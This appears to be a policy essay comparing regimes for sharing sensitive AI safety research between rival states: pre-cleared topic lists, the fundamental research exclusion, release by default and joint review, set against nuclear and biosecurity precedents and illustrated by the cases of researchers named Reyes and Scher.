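Clearing topics in advance has the best record. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared whole fields of research in 1948, and the 1994 agreement with Russia cleared topics for talks between weapons scientists. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the list of research priorities that Bengio and colleagues drew up with American and Chinese contributors. The list includes shared reporting of serious cyber incidents and shared filters for removing weapons-related material from training data. It has no legal force, so relying on it would be no defence for a scientist who broke an export rule.

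An official list could start with incident definitions, reporting forms and verification methods that reveal nothing about particular chips. Reyes would then not have to ask permission for each conversation. The main drawback is that somebody must keep the list up to date in a field that changes within months. Discussions also drift to new topics, as the Russian exchange did when it moved from containers to measuring warheads.

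The fundamental research exclusion has given work meant for publication a safe harbour in the United States since 1985. Its advantage for AI is that reviewers don't have to read every paper. But it protects dangerous results as well as harmless ones if the author plans to publish them, and it doesn't help with material that people should not publish, such as Reyes's incident report, whose details developers need before attackers see them. Officials could extend the protection to confidential reports between named safety teams, provided that the sender had removed attack details and kept a record. This would be new, and it would require trusting the recipients to keep the report confidential, which the H5N1 papers showed is hard to arrange for a large and scattered group.

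Release by default means that an item goes out if reviewers miss their deadline. None of the three regimes works this way for a whole application. The biology board's deadline is only a target, and an exporter whose case runs late still has no licence. The closest example is a private contract that gives a sponsor a fixed time to check a university's draft. For exchange with a rival state, release by default is still only a proposal.

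Releasing items by default when reviewers miss a deadline would put pressure on slow reviewers, but the cases that take longest are likely to be the difficult ones. Suppose reviewers run out of time on 100 of 1,000 items. If 2 percent of the items are dangerous, a random 100 would include about two, but a backlog of hard cases might include ten. Officials might also refuse items on the last day to avoid a release they could be blamed for. Both problems would be smaller if the default applied only to topics where mistakes do limited harm. It could suit an incident report with the attack details removed, but it would be reckless for the biological test set.

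Governments have tried parts of joint review, in the British and American guide to declassifying fusion research and in the 1994 agreement's provision for shared publication criteria. Scher proposes an international body, which no government has set up, to review AI research plans in advance and papers before publication. Its purpose would be to enforce a ban on dangerous research rather than to help scientists share safe work.

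Joint review is a poor way to decide whether a rival may see a paper, because the rival's reviewers would have to read it first. It makes more sense as a later step, after each government has cleared its own scientists' contribution. Reviewers from both countries could then look for details that neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have. Even then, either side could use its veto to delay embarrassing results, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research. Reyes and her colleagues could try joint review on a single co-authored paper about incident reporting, where a long delay would do little harm beyond a missed conference deadline.
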